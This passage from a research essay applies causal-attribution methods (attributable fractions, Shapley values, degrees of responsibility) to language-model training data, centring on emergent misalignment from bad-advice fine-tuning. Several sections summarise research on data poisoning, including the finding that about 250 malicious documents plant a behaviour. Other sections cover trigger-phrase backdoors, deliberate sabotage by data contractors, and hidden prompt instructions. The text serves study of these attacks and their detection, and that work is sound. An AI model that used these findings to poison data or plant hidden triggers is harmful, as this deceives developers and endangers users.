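Krieger's criticism leaves open whether any effect can be divided among its causes. Sober (1988) argues in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* that some can. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, each would produce a certain acceleration by itself, and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two, so we can say how much of it came from gravity. A corn plant's height cannot be divided this way between genes and soil, because a plant without genes or without nutrients would not grow at all. Krieger quotes a similar comparison from the primatologist Hans Kummer, who thought it useless to ask whether distant drumming comes from the drummer or the drum.

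A statistician can still calculate how much of the variation in the plants' height goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in soil. But these shares describe a whole field of plants, and they change if somebody sows a more varied mix of seed. They cannot be used to work out how many inches of one plant's height came from its genes.

Krieger retells a story, told by the biologist Lancelot Hogben in 1933, that shows how misleading such figures can be. A city under siege has run out of food containing certain vitamins, and a million children are stunted. One biochemist has kept a small supply for his own four children, who grow normally. Official statisticians report that differences in diet explain far less than 1% of the variation in the children's weight, and conclude that better food would hardly help. In fact, vitamins would help nearly every child. Diet explains so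 little of the variation because almost all the children have the same bad diet.

Tomasetti and Vogelstein made a similar mistake in a 2015 article in *Science*. They found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of stem cell divisions in a tissue and the lifetime risk of cancer there. Because the square of 0.81 is about 0.65, they concluded that most of the variation in risk among tissues was due to bad luck in cell division, leaving only a third for environment and inheritance. Weinberg and Zaykin replied with a thought experiment that Krieger reproduces. Suppose the whole population is exposed to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would be due to the chemical, but the correlation would stay the same because the risk would double in every tissue. Likewise, if a company fine-tuned all its models on the bad career advice, nobody could tell how much harm the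 advice did by comparing those models with each other.

Cases of a disease can be added up, so its rate may look more like Sober's particle than his plant. But even when the extra risks from two exposures add exactly, the exposures may not have acted separately. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people. One falls ill if she has either of two exposures, and the other falls ill only if he has both. With either exposure alone, one of them falls ill, and with both exposures, both do. The rates would be the same if the first exposure harmed only her and the second harmed only him, so we cannot tell from the rates whether his illness has two causes or one.

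### Removing one cause at a time

One way to avoid counting cases twice is to remove the causes in a fixed order and give each the cases that disappear when it goes. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, credit this method to Eide and Gefeller, who introduced it in 1995. If the causes in a set S have already gone, the sequential attributable fraction of the next cause, j, is

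[P(disease without S) − P(disease without S and j)] / P(disease).

Among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, removing smoking first prevents 384 of the 451 cases, or 85.1%. Removing asbestos next prevents another 55, or 12.2%. In the other order, removing asbestos prevents 78.9% of the cases and removing smoking prevents another 18.4%. The total is 97.3% either way, since both orders end with both exposures removed.

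The order in which we remove causes can change the share each one receives. Benichou gives the example of a French study of oesophageal cancer, in which heavier drinking and heavier smoking together account for 86.2% of cases, without adjustment for other factors. If we remove drinking first, its share is 70.9% and smoking adds 15.3%. If we remove smoking first, its share is 32.4% and drinking adds 53.8%. A health ministry that plans to tackle drinking before smoking has a reason to prefer the first pair of numbers. That reason does not apply to a cancer that has already occurred, because nobody removed the causes in any order.

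Eide and Gefeller therefore also proposed the average attributable fraction, which is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over every possible order. In the French study, the average fraction is 62.4% for drinking and 23.9% for smoking. For lung cancer among people with both exposures, it is 51.8% for smoking and 45.6% for asbestos.

Ferguson and colleagues point out that removing one cause can change another. A better diet prevents some strokes directly, but it also lowers blood pressure, so fewer people have high blood pressure by the time that factor is removed. Most calculations ignore this effect. Ferguson and colleagues included it by using a model of how ten risk factors for stroke affect one another. Ten factors can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, so researchers draw a random sample of orders instead of computing them all. Ferguson and colleagues had earlier suggested a sample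 of at least 1,000.

### The Shapley value

The same average appeared in economics four decades earlier. Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide the gains from cooperation among players who produce more together than separately. His answer, the Shapley value, introduces the players one at a time and gives each one the average amount it adds over all orders. Let v(S) be the number of cases when only the factors in S are present. With n factors, the share of factor i is

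φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(factors before i, together with i) − v(factors before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Smoking adds 83 cases if it comes before asbestos and 384 if it comes after, so its share is

½[(95 − 12) + (451 − 67)] = 233.5 cases.

For asbestos the result is 205.5. The two results are 51.8% and 45.6% of the 451 cases, the same as the average attributable fractions. They must match because introducing the factors in one order is the same as removing them in the reverse order, and both rules average over all orders.

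What distinguishes the Shapley value from other ways of dividing a total is a theorem. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, now known as the Shapley axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the effect of all the factors together.
- Symmetry: two factors get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every set of the other factors.
- Null player: a factor that never adds anything gets nothing.
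- Additivity: if we add two effects together, each factor's share of the sum is its share of one plus its share of the other.

We can apply the axioms to the lung cancer example, where the exposures caused 439 cases. Of these, 83 appear whenever people smoke, 55 appear whenever they work with asbestos, and 301 appear only when they do both. Additivity lets us divide each group separately. Asbestos adds nothing to the 83, so it gets none of them under the null player axiom, and smoking then gets them all under efficiency. In the same way, asbestos gets all of the 55. The two factors are interchangeable in the 301, so under symmetry each gets half. Smoking's share is therefore 83 + 150.5 = 233.5 cases.

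### The convention behind 51.77%

Luo and colleagues reach the same figures by a different method. They classify the people with lung cancer by what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures, and assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. Within each type, a single active cause gets 100% of the responsibility, two active causes get 50% each, and an inactive cause gets none. In the table, p is the unknown number of people for whom either exposure alone would have been enough. The risks imply only that p lies between 0 and 55.

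| When the person gets lung cancer | Cases | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 301 + p | 50% | 50% |
| Whenever smoking is present | 83 − p | 100% | 0% |
| Whenever asbestos is present | 55 − p | 0% | 100% |
| Whenever at least one exposure is present | p | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 12 | 0% | 0% |

Smoking's total is

½(301 + p) + (83 − p) + ½p = 233.5 cases.

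That is 51.77% of the 451 cases. Asbestos gets 45.57%, and the remaining 2.66% are the 12 cases that would have occurred anyway. Luo and colleagues' rule is the Shapley value applied to each patient, although they do not mention it by name. If a patient needed both exposures, the cancer is added by whichever exposure comes second in an order, and if either would have been enough, by whichever comes first. Each exposure comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so the two share the case equally either way.

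The unknown p cancels out, as Pearce and Greenland's two people illustrate. Raising p by one replaces a patient harmed only by smoking and a patient harmed only by asbestos with one who was harmed only because of having both exposures and one whom either exposure alone would have harmed. Smoking gets one case from the first pair and half a case from each patient in the second, so its total is the same. The convention therefore gives an exact answer even though nobody can tell which pair is real.

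That exactness does not make the convention correct, and Luo and colleagues try others. One is meant for workplace cases in which an employer's negligence seems worse than a worker's smoking. It assigns asbestos 60% of the cases that needed both exposures and 20% of those in which only smoking was active. Asbestos's overall share rises to between 56% and 57%, depending on p. Another rule assigns part of every case to background factors such as genetic vulnerability, and asbestos's share falls to 30%.

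These rules differ in several ways, but how they divide jointly caused cases is enough to produce large differences. If p is zero, smoking gets its own 83 cases plus whatever part of the 301 jointly caused cases we assign to it, so its share can be anything from 18% to 85%. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in law, economics or epidemiology, and say a full ethical analysis is beyond the scope of their paper.

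The choice of rule matters less when fewer cases need both causes. In a hypothetical variation, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone to 4.00% and leave the other risks unchanged. At most 11% of the cases among people exposed to both then need both exposures, compared with at least 67% in the real data. All four of their rules give asbestos a larger share than smoking, even one designed to give smoking extra weight.

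The 2.66% remainder does not measure how much susceptibility contributed to the cancers. More than 95% of the people with both exposures did not get lung cancer, so those who did presumably differed in some way. If we count this susceptibility as a third cause and assume that every case needs it, the Shapley value gives about 40% to susceptibility, 31% to smoking and 28% to asbestos. Smoking's share falls from 52% to 31% because we added a cause, although the risks and the patients are the same.

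### Responsibility without a fixed total

As the election example showed, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. A cause's degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. If a patient's cancer required both exposures, each exposure has a degree of 1. If either exposure would have been enough, we must remove one before the cancer depends on the other, so each has a degree of 1/2.

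Averaged over the 451 cases, smoking's degree is (384 + p/2)/451, which is between 85% and 91%. For asbestos the range is 79% to 85%. Together they total between 164% and 176%, so this measure keeps the overlap that the Shapley value divides. When p is zero, the averages equal the two excess fractions.

The difference grows with the number of causes. If ten people each commit an act that would have caused a harm alone, each person's share is 1/10 under both measures. But if the harm needed all ten acts, each person's Shapley value is still 1/10, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/6. A saboteur can therefore reduce his Shapley value, but not his degree of responsibility, by making his plan require more accomplices.

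The two approaches also use different information. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everybody else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. The bank never looked at her credit score, so it rejected her for being a woman. However, SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit.

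An equal split follows from the bank's rule even without any correlation between gender and credit, though Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the split to SHAP's reliance on correlations. Starting from a man with good credit, changing either the gender to female or the credit to bad is enough for rejection. Whichever change comes first in an order therefore gets the whole rejection, and averaging over the two orders gives each 50%. The calculation uses only the bank's final decision for each kind of applicant, not the steps that led to it.

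The kind of analysis of actual causes that Chockler and Halpern build on can include those steps. An investigator holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and considers what would have happened if she had been a man. She would have got the loan. Nothing else had to change, so k is zero and her gender has a degree of responsibility of 1. Her credit was not a cause and has no responsibility. But to get this answer, the investigator must know how the bank makes its decisions. For a language model, that would mean knowing how each group of training examples led to a particular answer, which retraining on different subsets of the data does not reveal.

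### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to machine learning in *Data Shapley*. The players are now training examples, and v(S) is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, for a model trained only on the examples in S. An example's value is the improvement from adding it to the training set, averaged over all orders in which the examples could be added. With 5,900 examples the exact calculation would need 2⁵⁹⁰⁰ training runs, one for each subset. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, as epidemiologists do, and stop partway through an order once further examples hardly change the model's performance.

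To study harm, we can define v(S) as the percentage of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on S. For the career dataset, v is about 45 with all the examples and under 5 with none, so the examples' values add up to at least 40 percentage points. Having a total that reflects the harm is an advantage over influence functions, whose scores add up to zero at an optimum. If all 5,900 examples were interchangeable, each would get about 0.007 points, and the contractor's 600 answers would get about 4 points in total.

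The calculation also works for groups of examples. Suppose two contractors, A and B, wrote all the data, and the rate of misaligned answers is 5% without either's work, 15% with A's alone, 20% with B's alone, and 45% with both. A's work adds 10 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so A's value is the average, 17.5 points. B's work adds 15 or 30, so B's value is 22.5. The two values sum to 40 points, the full rise from 5% to 45%.

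Whether these numbers can serve as shares of blame depends on the axioms, which are less convincing for blame than for measuring effects. Symmetry requires equal shares for two contractors whose answers have the same effect on the model, even if only one meant to sabotage the assistant and so is more to blame. Luo and colleagues' workplace-oriented rule drops equal treatment for a similar reason.

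The null player axiom is right about causal effects, since answers that never change the model's behaviour have not contributed to it. But a contractor who writes harmful answers on purpose may deserve blame even if the model learns nothing from them. We can also object to additivity because it lets harms and benefits cancel. Suppose one source raises the rate of advice to commit fraud by 3 percentage points and lowers the rate of advice to use violence by the same amount. Its share of the combined rate is zero. Users who were advised to commit fraud could reasonably say that preventing a different harm does not excuse this one.

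Efficiency makes sense for dividing a payment, because the shares have to add up to a fixed sum. Blame doesn't have a fixed total, so if a harm needed the deliberate work of two saboteurs, we may hold both fully to blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure allows this when each knew what the other was doing. How much each should pay is a separate legal question. Some researchers consider efficiency dispensable even for valuing data. Kwon and Zou (2022) dropped it in *Beta Shapley*, which gives different weights to an example's effects on small and large training sets.

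Someone who accepts all four axioms must still decide what counts as a player, because different choices can satisfy the axioms but give different shares. Suppose that a harm required every answer in a dataset written by two contractors, one of whom wrote 600 answers and the other 5,300. If the contractors are the players, each gets 50%. If the individual answers are the players, each answer gets an equal share, so the first contractor gets about 10% and the second about 90%.

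## Redundant training examples: causes whose removal changes nothing

When training sources are redundant, removing any one of them does not prevent the harm because the others suffice. Their shares can therefore add up to almost zero, even if the sources together produce all of the harm. By contrast, the shares of smoking and asbestos add up to more than 100% because many lung cancers would not have occurred without both exposures.

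### Two sixes

Suppose again that a model with a single weight predicts the mean of its training numbers, which here are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6. It misbehaves whenever its prediction is above 1. The mean is 2.4, so it misbehaves. If we remove either 6 alone, the mean falls to 1.5 and it still misbehaves. If we remove both, the mean falls to 0 and the misbehaviour stops.

Removing either 6 alone does not change whether the model misbehaves, but together the two 6s are the whole cause. Removing a single 0 does not stop the misbehaviour either, so an investigator who removed one number at a time would get the same result for all five. The 6s fit the philosopher David Lewis's definition of redundant causes, which Gatto and Campbell quote: either one alone would still have led to the outcome, but the outcome would not have occurred if both had been absent.

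Influence scores do distinguish the 6s from the 0s, because they measure how much each number shifts the prediction, not whether the prediction crosses 1. Each 6 has an influence of +3.6 and each 0 an influence of −2.4. The estimated effect of removing one 6 is −3.6/5 = −0.72. Adding the estimates for both 6s gives a predicted mean of 2.4 − 1.44 = 0.96, but the true mean after removing them is 0. If the threshold for misbehaviour were 0.9, this estimate would wrongly predict that the model still misbehaves without the 6s.

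Exact leave-one-out effects don't sum to the effect of removing the whole group either. Removing one 6 lowers the mean by 0.9, but removing the second lowers it by another 1.5. Adding one 6 to the three 0s raises the mean by 1.5, and adding the second raises it by only 0.9. The effects of similar examples tend to shrink as we add more of them and grow as we take more away. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that individual influences add up because of the straight-line approximation, not because retraining works that way. They add a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two change the behaviour in similar ways. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, with groups chosen to contain similar examples, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects by up to 0.67.

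As in the toy example, summed influence scores usually underestimate how much removing a group of examples would change the model. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared summed scores with retraining for 1,700 groups of related examples in each of several datasets. The sums usually ranked the groups well but were too low.

### Removing and keeping parts of the career dataset

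The career experiment shows the same pattern in a language model. Paulo and colleagues scored all 5,900 examples of bad advice, retrained OLMo 3 7B on different parts of the dataset, and measured the rate of misaligned answers. To allow for chance, they trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four random starting points for the newly added weights and three orders of the data.

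Their scores measured a behaviour close to the one they cared about. They sampled ten answers to each test question from the fine-tuned model and weighted each answer by how far its grade from the judge was from the average for that question. The scores therefore reflect what makes an answer more misaligned than other answers to the same question, rather than what makes the model write fluent advice.

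| Training data | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| All except a random 20% | about 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| A random 5% only | slightly above 45% |

The removals test necessity. No random fifth of the dataset was necessary for the 45% rate, and even the fifth with the highest scores accounted for only about 5 percentage points. The last row tests sufficiency. A random 5% is 295 examples, so if we split the dataset at random into 20 parts, we would expect each part to produce the full effect alone. If 20 contractors had written one part each, the model would have been just as misaligned without any one contractor's work. Each contractor's excess fraction would be about zero, although the dataset as a whole accounts for at least 89% of the misaligned answers.

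A random 1%, or 59 examples, was not enough. A sufficient cause must be minimal, so under this training procedure one made up of ordinary examples probably has between 59 and 295 members. The 59 examples fell short partly because they fill fewer than four batches, which makes training very short. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

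The least influential fifth is the hardest to interpret. Removing it raised the rate by almost 10 points, so its excess fraction is about −22%, as if these examples protected the model. But when Paulo and colleagues trained a model on this fifth alone, it still became misaligned. The same advice therefore increases misalignment when it is the only training data and reduces it when the data also includes worse advice.

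One possible explanation is that the rate depends more on the average strength of the advice than on its total amount. For example, the mean of 3 and 9 is 6, so removing the 3 raises the mean to 9, even though a model trained only on the 3 would still predict more than 0. This would also explain why random removals change so little and why a random 5% is enough, since a random sample has about the same average as the whole. Paulo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that influence scores cannot reveal interactions between particular kinds of examples.

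The scores did reflect differences between individual examples. Paulo and colleagues divided the dataset into ten groups by score and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the top group raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 points and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. The most influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but a language model's ratings of these qualities predicted the retraining results less well than the influence scores did.

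How harmful an example looks is also an imperfect guide to how much removing it reduces misalignment. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. Yet removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful.

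Which examples matter most depends on the model. For two runs of the same model, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for bad career advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same answers from a contractor could therefore be among the most influential for one company's model and among the least influential for another's.

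Redundancy probably also limits what companies can achieve by removing data from realistic datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, removed a fifth of a public post-training dataset of about 939,000 examples, choosing those whose gradients were most similar to the gradients of unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the trained models by up to 22%. The remaining weakness could come from the data they kept or from earlier training, and this experiment alone cannot show which.

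### Thresholds

Redundancy is most complete when a behaviour appears only after a model has seen enough examples of a certain kind. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of several sizes on data containing different numbers of malicious documents. The models acquired the planted behaviour with 250 such documents but not with 100. The number needed was about the same for all the models, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

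If a corpus contains 250 malicious documents from each of two sources, removing either source leaves enough to produce the behaviour, so neither has an excess effect. If only one of these sources is present, its excess effect is the whole behaviour. The apparent effect of one source's documents therefore depends on whether somebody else planted documents too.

Bad training examples can change a model internally before they change its measured behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with different proportions of bad ones. Misalignment appeared on their test questions when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for insecure code it took 75%. The internal feature they associate with a toxic persona was already substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad. The first few hundred bad answers had therefore moved the model towards misalignment, even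 though its test answers showed none.

A test can also miss the effect of training data because of how its questions are worded. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as code. An investigator who removed that 20% and repeated the standard test would see no change and might conclude that the code was harmless.

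If removing a training example produces no measured change, the example may have had no effect, other examples may have been enough to produce the same effect without it, or the test may not have measured the effect it had.

### Images that depend on no single source

Image generators provide the clearest evidence that an output may depend on no single training source. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) studies how a generated image would change if each source in turn had been left out of training. Retraining the generator once for every source would take too long, so the paper uses generators built from parts that can be switched off.

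In most of Dai and Gifford's experiments, each generator consisted of 22 or 24 smaller models, each trained on about half of the training images. The generator averaged their predictions to produce a picture. Dai and Gifford assigned each source to a different combination of the smaller models. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the picture again from the same random noise. Every other source had contributed to at least one remaining model, so no other source was removed completely.

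Dai and Gifford called the largest change that removing any one source could make to an image its counterfactual radius. If the radius is zero, removing any single source leaves the image exactly the same, and they call the image unattributable. Among 3,731 handwritten digits generated in pure black and white, 14 were unattributable. The sources were 190 random groups of the roughly 60,000 training digits, so each removal took out about 316 digits and still did not change a single pixel of these 14 images.

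Exact matches are unlikely when the shades can vary continuously. However, across 23 generators, each trained on between 256 and about 163,000 images, the average radius shrank as the training sets grew. With large training sets, removing even a training image that closely resembled the generated one sometimes made no visible difference.

The design may exaggerate the effect, because a generator can work with parts switched off only if those parts are redundant. Dai and Gifford compared their method with retraining and found similar patterns, but the comparison that removed one image at a time used only 384 training images.

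The toy model shows why redundancy should grow with the size of the dataset. If the dataset has 300 zeros and 200 sixes, the proportions are unchanged and the mean is still 2.4. Removing one 6 now lowers the mean by only about 0.007, and an investigator would have to remove 140 of the 200 sixes to bring it down to 1. With five numbers, removing two was enough. The sixes have the same total effect on the mean in both datasets, but in the larger one each six contributes less of that effect and has more substitutes.

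Dai and Gifford call each unchanged image a "certificate of non-attributability" for the missing source, and suggest that such images might fall outside existing copyright standards. But the certificate shows only that the source was not needed. Concluding that the source played no part makes the same mistake as treating an excess fraction of zero as an etiologic fraction of zero. It would also mean that neither 6 in the original toy model could be a source of its misbehaviour. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they never removed several sources together, which is the only way to find out which groups of sources an image depends on.

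*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents algorithms for finding such groups, which use estimated effects to search for the smallest set of training points whose removal would reverse a model's decision. The size of this set is a useful measure of redundancy and is closely related to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. In the larger toy model, 139 other sixes must be removed before the outcome depends on any particular one, so each six has a degree of 1/140. But finding a smallest set does not show which particular sixes are responsible, because removing any 140 of the 200 would change the outcome.

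Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, question whether a behaviour can be traced to a set of examples that is small compared with the whole dataset, which they argue research on data attribution depends on. They instead propose measuring how densely the training data covers the region around a question. When they added paraphrases of test questions to a model's fine-tuning data, both this density and the model's accuracy on those questions increased.

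When training examples are redundant, the density of similar examples is a more natural description than a list of individual ones, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that, in ordinary pretraining data, a model predicted a text slightly better when the text's nearest neighbours were closer, but the relationship reversed when they estimated density from a random sample of the data.

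### From patients to training runs

Greenland and Robins defined their types of case for diseases. Extending these types to training examples is a proposal, not an established method. The proposal treats a training run as the patient, a source of training data as the exposure, and the first appearance of the harmful behaviour as the onset of disease.

| Type | Disease | Training run |
|---|---|---|
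| 0 | No effect on onset | Without the source, the behaviour appears at the same step |
| 1 | Earlier onset only | Without the source, the behaviour appears later, but before training ends |
| 2 | Excess case | Without the source, the behaviour does not appear by the end of training |

Developers can repeat a training run, which doctors can't do with a patient's medical history. Gatto and Campbell use an imaginary study to explain why this would be useful. For 12 years, researchers follow 100 people with a certain genetic deletion and 100 others who are identical except that they lack it. Five people with the deletion develop liver cancer, compared with three of the others, so the excess fraction is 2/5. But in one more of the five cases, the deletion causes cancer while the matching person is still healthy, and that person later develops it from another cause. The deletion was therefore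 a cause in three of the five cases, and the etiologic fraction is 3/5.

To find that third case, the researchers would have to compare each patient with an identical person at the moment the disease began. Gatto and Campbell conclude that epidemiology has no method for this. In machine learning, a developer can start two runs from the same weights, give them the same batches in the same order, and leave one example out of the second run. Dai and Gifford did this in their test with 384 images, replacing the omitted image with a black one so that nothing else about the batches changed.

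The answer applies to one particular run. Estimating an example's average effect takes many more runs, because results vary by chance from run to run. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the desired error. If chance typically moves the misalignment rate by 3 percentage points, measuring an average to within 0.3 points takes about 100 runs, and to within 0.01 points about 90,000. This is impractical for single examples but practical for a source that supplied a tenth of a fine-tuning dataset.

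Training also differs from disease because a developer can record the whole mechanism, including every batch, gradient and change to the weights. Even with that record, etiologic cases are hard to count, because almost every example changes the weights and so affects every later step. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes a related point about leave-one-out tests. Removing an example changes every later state of the model, so the difference after retraining is not the same as the example's effect in the original run.

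On a strict etiologic reading, nearly all of the examples therefore played a part in every answer. Each of the 5,900 pieces of career advice would have an etiologic fraction close to 100%, and so would most of the harmless documents in the pretraining corpus. They are causes in the same sense that oxygen is a cause of a house fire, which doesn't help anyone decide which data to remove or whom to blame.

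Wright and Puppe's test gives a better answer. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set. In the larger toy model, the mean of the 300 zeros and 61 sixes is just above 1, and with 60 sixes it is exactly 1. Each of the 200 sixes belongs to a set of 61 in which it is necessary, so all of them qualify as causes. The zeros never qualify, because removing a zero can only raise the mean. The test therefore counts examples as causes even if they had substitutes, while still excluding data that changed the weights but did not contribute to the behaviour.

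The test is harder to apply to a language model. An investigator would need to find sets of examples that were only just sufficient, but the rate of misaligned answers may rise gradually as examples are added, with no clear point at which a set becomes sufficient. Even when the test identifies two sources as causes, it can't show which contributed more.

### The step at which the behaviour appears

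The types in the table depend on when the behaviour appears, so using them requires an equivalent of the date of diagnosis. The obvious choice is the training step at which a test first detects the behaviour.

Suppose the toy model receives the numbers 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 in that order and, after each one, predicts the mean of those received so far. Its predictions are 0, 3, 2, 3 and 2.4, so it starts to misbehave at the second step. Removing the first 6 would delay the start to the fourth step, while removing the second 6 would leave it at the second step. The first 6 is therefore a type 1 cause and the second is type 0, and neither is type 2.

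This resolves the redundancy, but the result depends on how the software shuffled the data. If the 6s came from different contractors, swapping them would swap their types. The final prediction of 2.4 also depends equally on both. Users normally use the finished model, so the source that first pushed it over the threshold is not obviously more responsible than one that later kept it there. The order of training would matter more if a company had released the model partway through.

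Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to find the step at which emergent misalignment begins. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved copies along the way, and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average acquired 93% of their eventual skill at writing insecure code by that point.

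The step at which the harmful behaviour appeared varied a lot by chance. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in another. With 128 examples in each batch, those steps are more than 1,500 examples apart, so comparing runs like these couldn't show how a single example affected the timing. The step also depends on the size of the test. With more questions, a smaller difference would be statistically significant, so the behaviour would seem to start earlier.

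Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that misalignment begins at a distinct moment. Earlier work had reported a sudden change of direction in the weights when it begins. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a sudden change in the weights in the first phase but not in the later ones, and such changes did not consistently coincide with changes in the model's answers. The rate of misaligned answers rose and fell during training. At first, the model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice, but this resistance mostly disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

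A behaviour that comes and goes during training has no single starting point, and an example's effect on it may also change. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found in a toy model and in language models that the influence of one piece of data on another can peak sharply or change sign as training moves through different stages. The same example could therefore delay the behaviour when shown early in training and hasten it when shown late.

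Time of onset is therefore a poor basis for dividing responsibility among training examples, but it can help in judging developers. If a model becomes misaligned only after it has learned most of its task, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, a company that tested copies during training could have stopped training in time.

### Grouping examples by source

Another response to redundancy is to remove larger groups. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) recommends scoring predefined groups of training data for this reason. Its example is a model that classifies each new case by its k most similar training points. If the dataset contains a few more than k identical points, removing the surplus changes no predictions, but removing all of them may change many.

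Grouping examples by source works when an example's substitutes come from the same source. If one contractor wrote both 6s in the original toy model, removing her work brings the mean down to 0, so her excess effect is the whole misbehaviour. If two contractors wrote one 6 each, neither has any excess effect, even though the numbers and the model are the same.

This makes excess effects easy to manipulate. A supplier that sold a company all 5,900 career answers would account for at least 89% of the misaligned answers. If the supplier had divided the work at random among ten subsidiaries, each subsidiary would account for almost none. Larger groups don't necessarily solve the problem, as Dai and Gifford's groups of 316 digits show. Investigators should therefore group examples by something that matters for responsibility, such as who decided to include them, and should choose the grouping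 before they see any results.

Investigators can also test each source by removing it from the dataset and, separately, by training on it alone. With ten sources and 12 runs per condition, this takes 240 fine-tuning runs. Arranging the sources in a ring and also removing each of the ten neighbouring pairs brings the total to 360. Testing all 45 possible pairs would take 540 runs for the pairs alone. For a random tenth of the career data, we expect removal to change the rate by about zero points and training on that tenth alone to raise it by about 40. Investigators need both results, because the first by itself would make the source look harmless and the second would make it look like the only cause.

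## Prompts and training data as joint causes of one output

The tests so far removed training data and kept the questions the same. An investigator can also keep the model the same and remove parts of the prompt. Each kind of test measures one cause's share, but we can't add the prompt's share to the training data's share, for the same reason we couldn't add the shares of smoking and asbestos.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

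Context attribution gives each part of a prompt a score for its effect on a particular reply. The parts may be words, sentences or whole documents, such as web pages that a search tool has added. The simplest score is again a leave-one-out effect. The investigator deletes one part, keeps the reply fixed, and measures how far the reply's log-probability falls. This needs no retraining, but the model must run once for every part of the prompt.

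Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs. Their software deletes a random half or so of the sentences, runs the model on the rest, and records the probability p of the original reply. It does this repeatedly and then fits the formula

log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the reply, which suits a sum of this kind because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are exactly zero, since most replies depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score a text of 98 sentences.

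The scores are good at finding certain causes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a text to make the model give an undesirable answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions first more than 95% of the time.

A high score means that a sentence led to the reply, not that it supports the reply. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, the sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement. A sentence that supports a statement can get a low score if the model would have made the statement anyway, from what it learned in training. The linear formula can fail when several sentences contain the same information, because the reply may change only if all of them are missing.

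The earlier words of a reply influence the later ones, which complicates the scoring. Suppose a model reads a text about a man and replies, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year the model has just written, so ContextCite may find no source for it in the text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) applies similar scores to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It also reduces the computation needed for scoring by learning to predict the effects of deletions using the model's attention weights, which govern how much each earlier token feeds into the next one.

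### Behaviour that needs both the training and the phrase

A developer or an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Context attribution would assign nearly 100% of the misbehaviour to the phrase, and retraining without the relevant examples would assign nearly 100% to the training data. Both results are correct, because the phrase and the training are joint causes, and the misbehaviour does not occur if either is missing.

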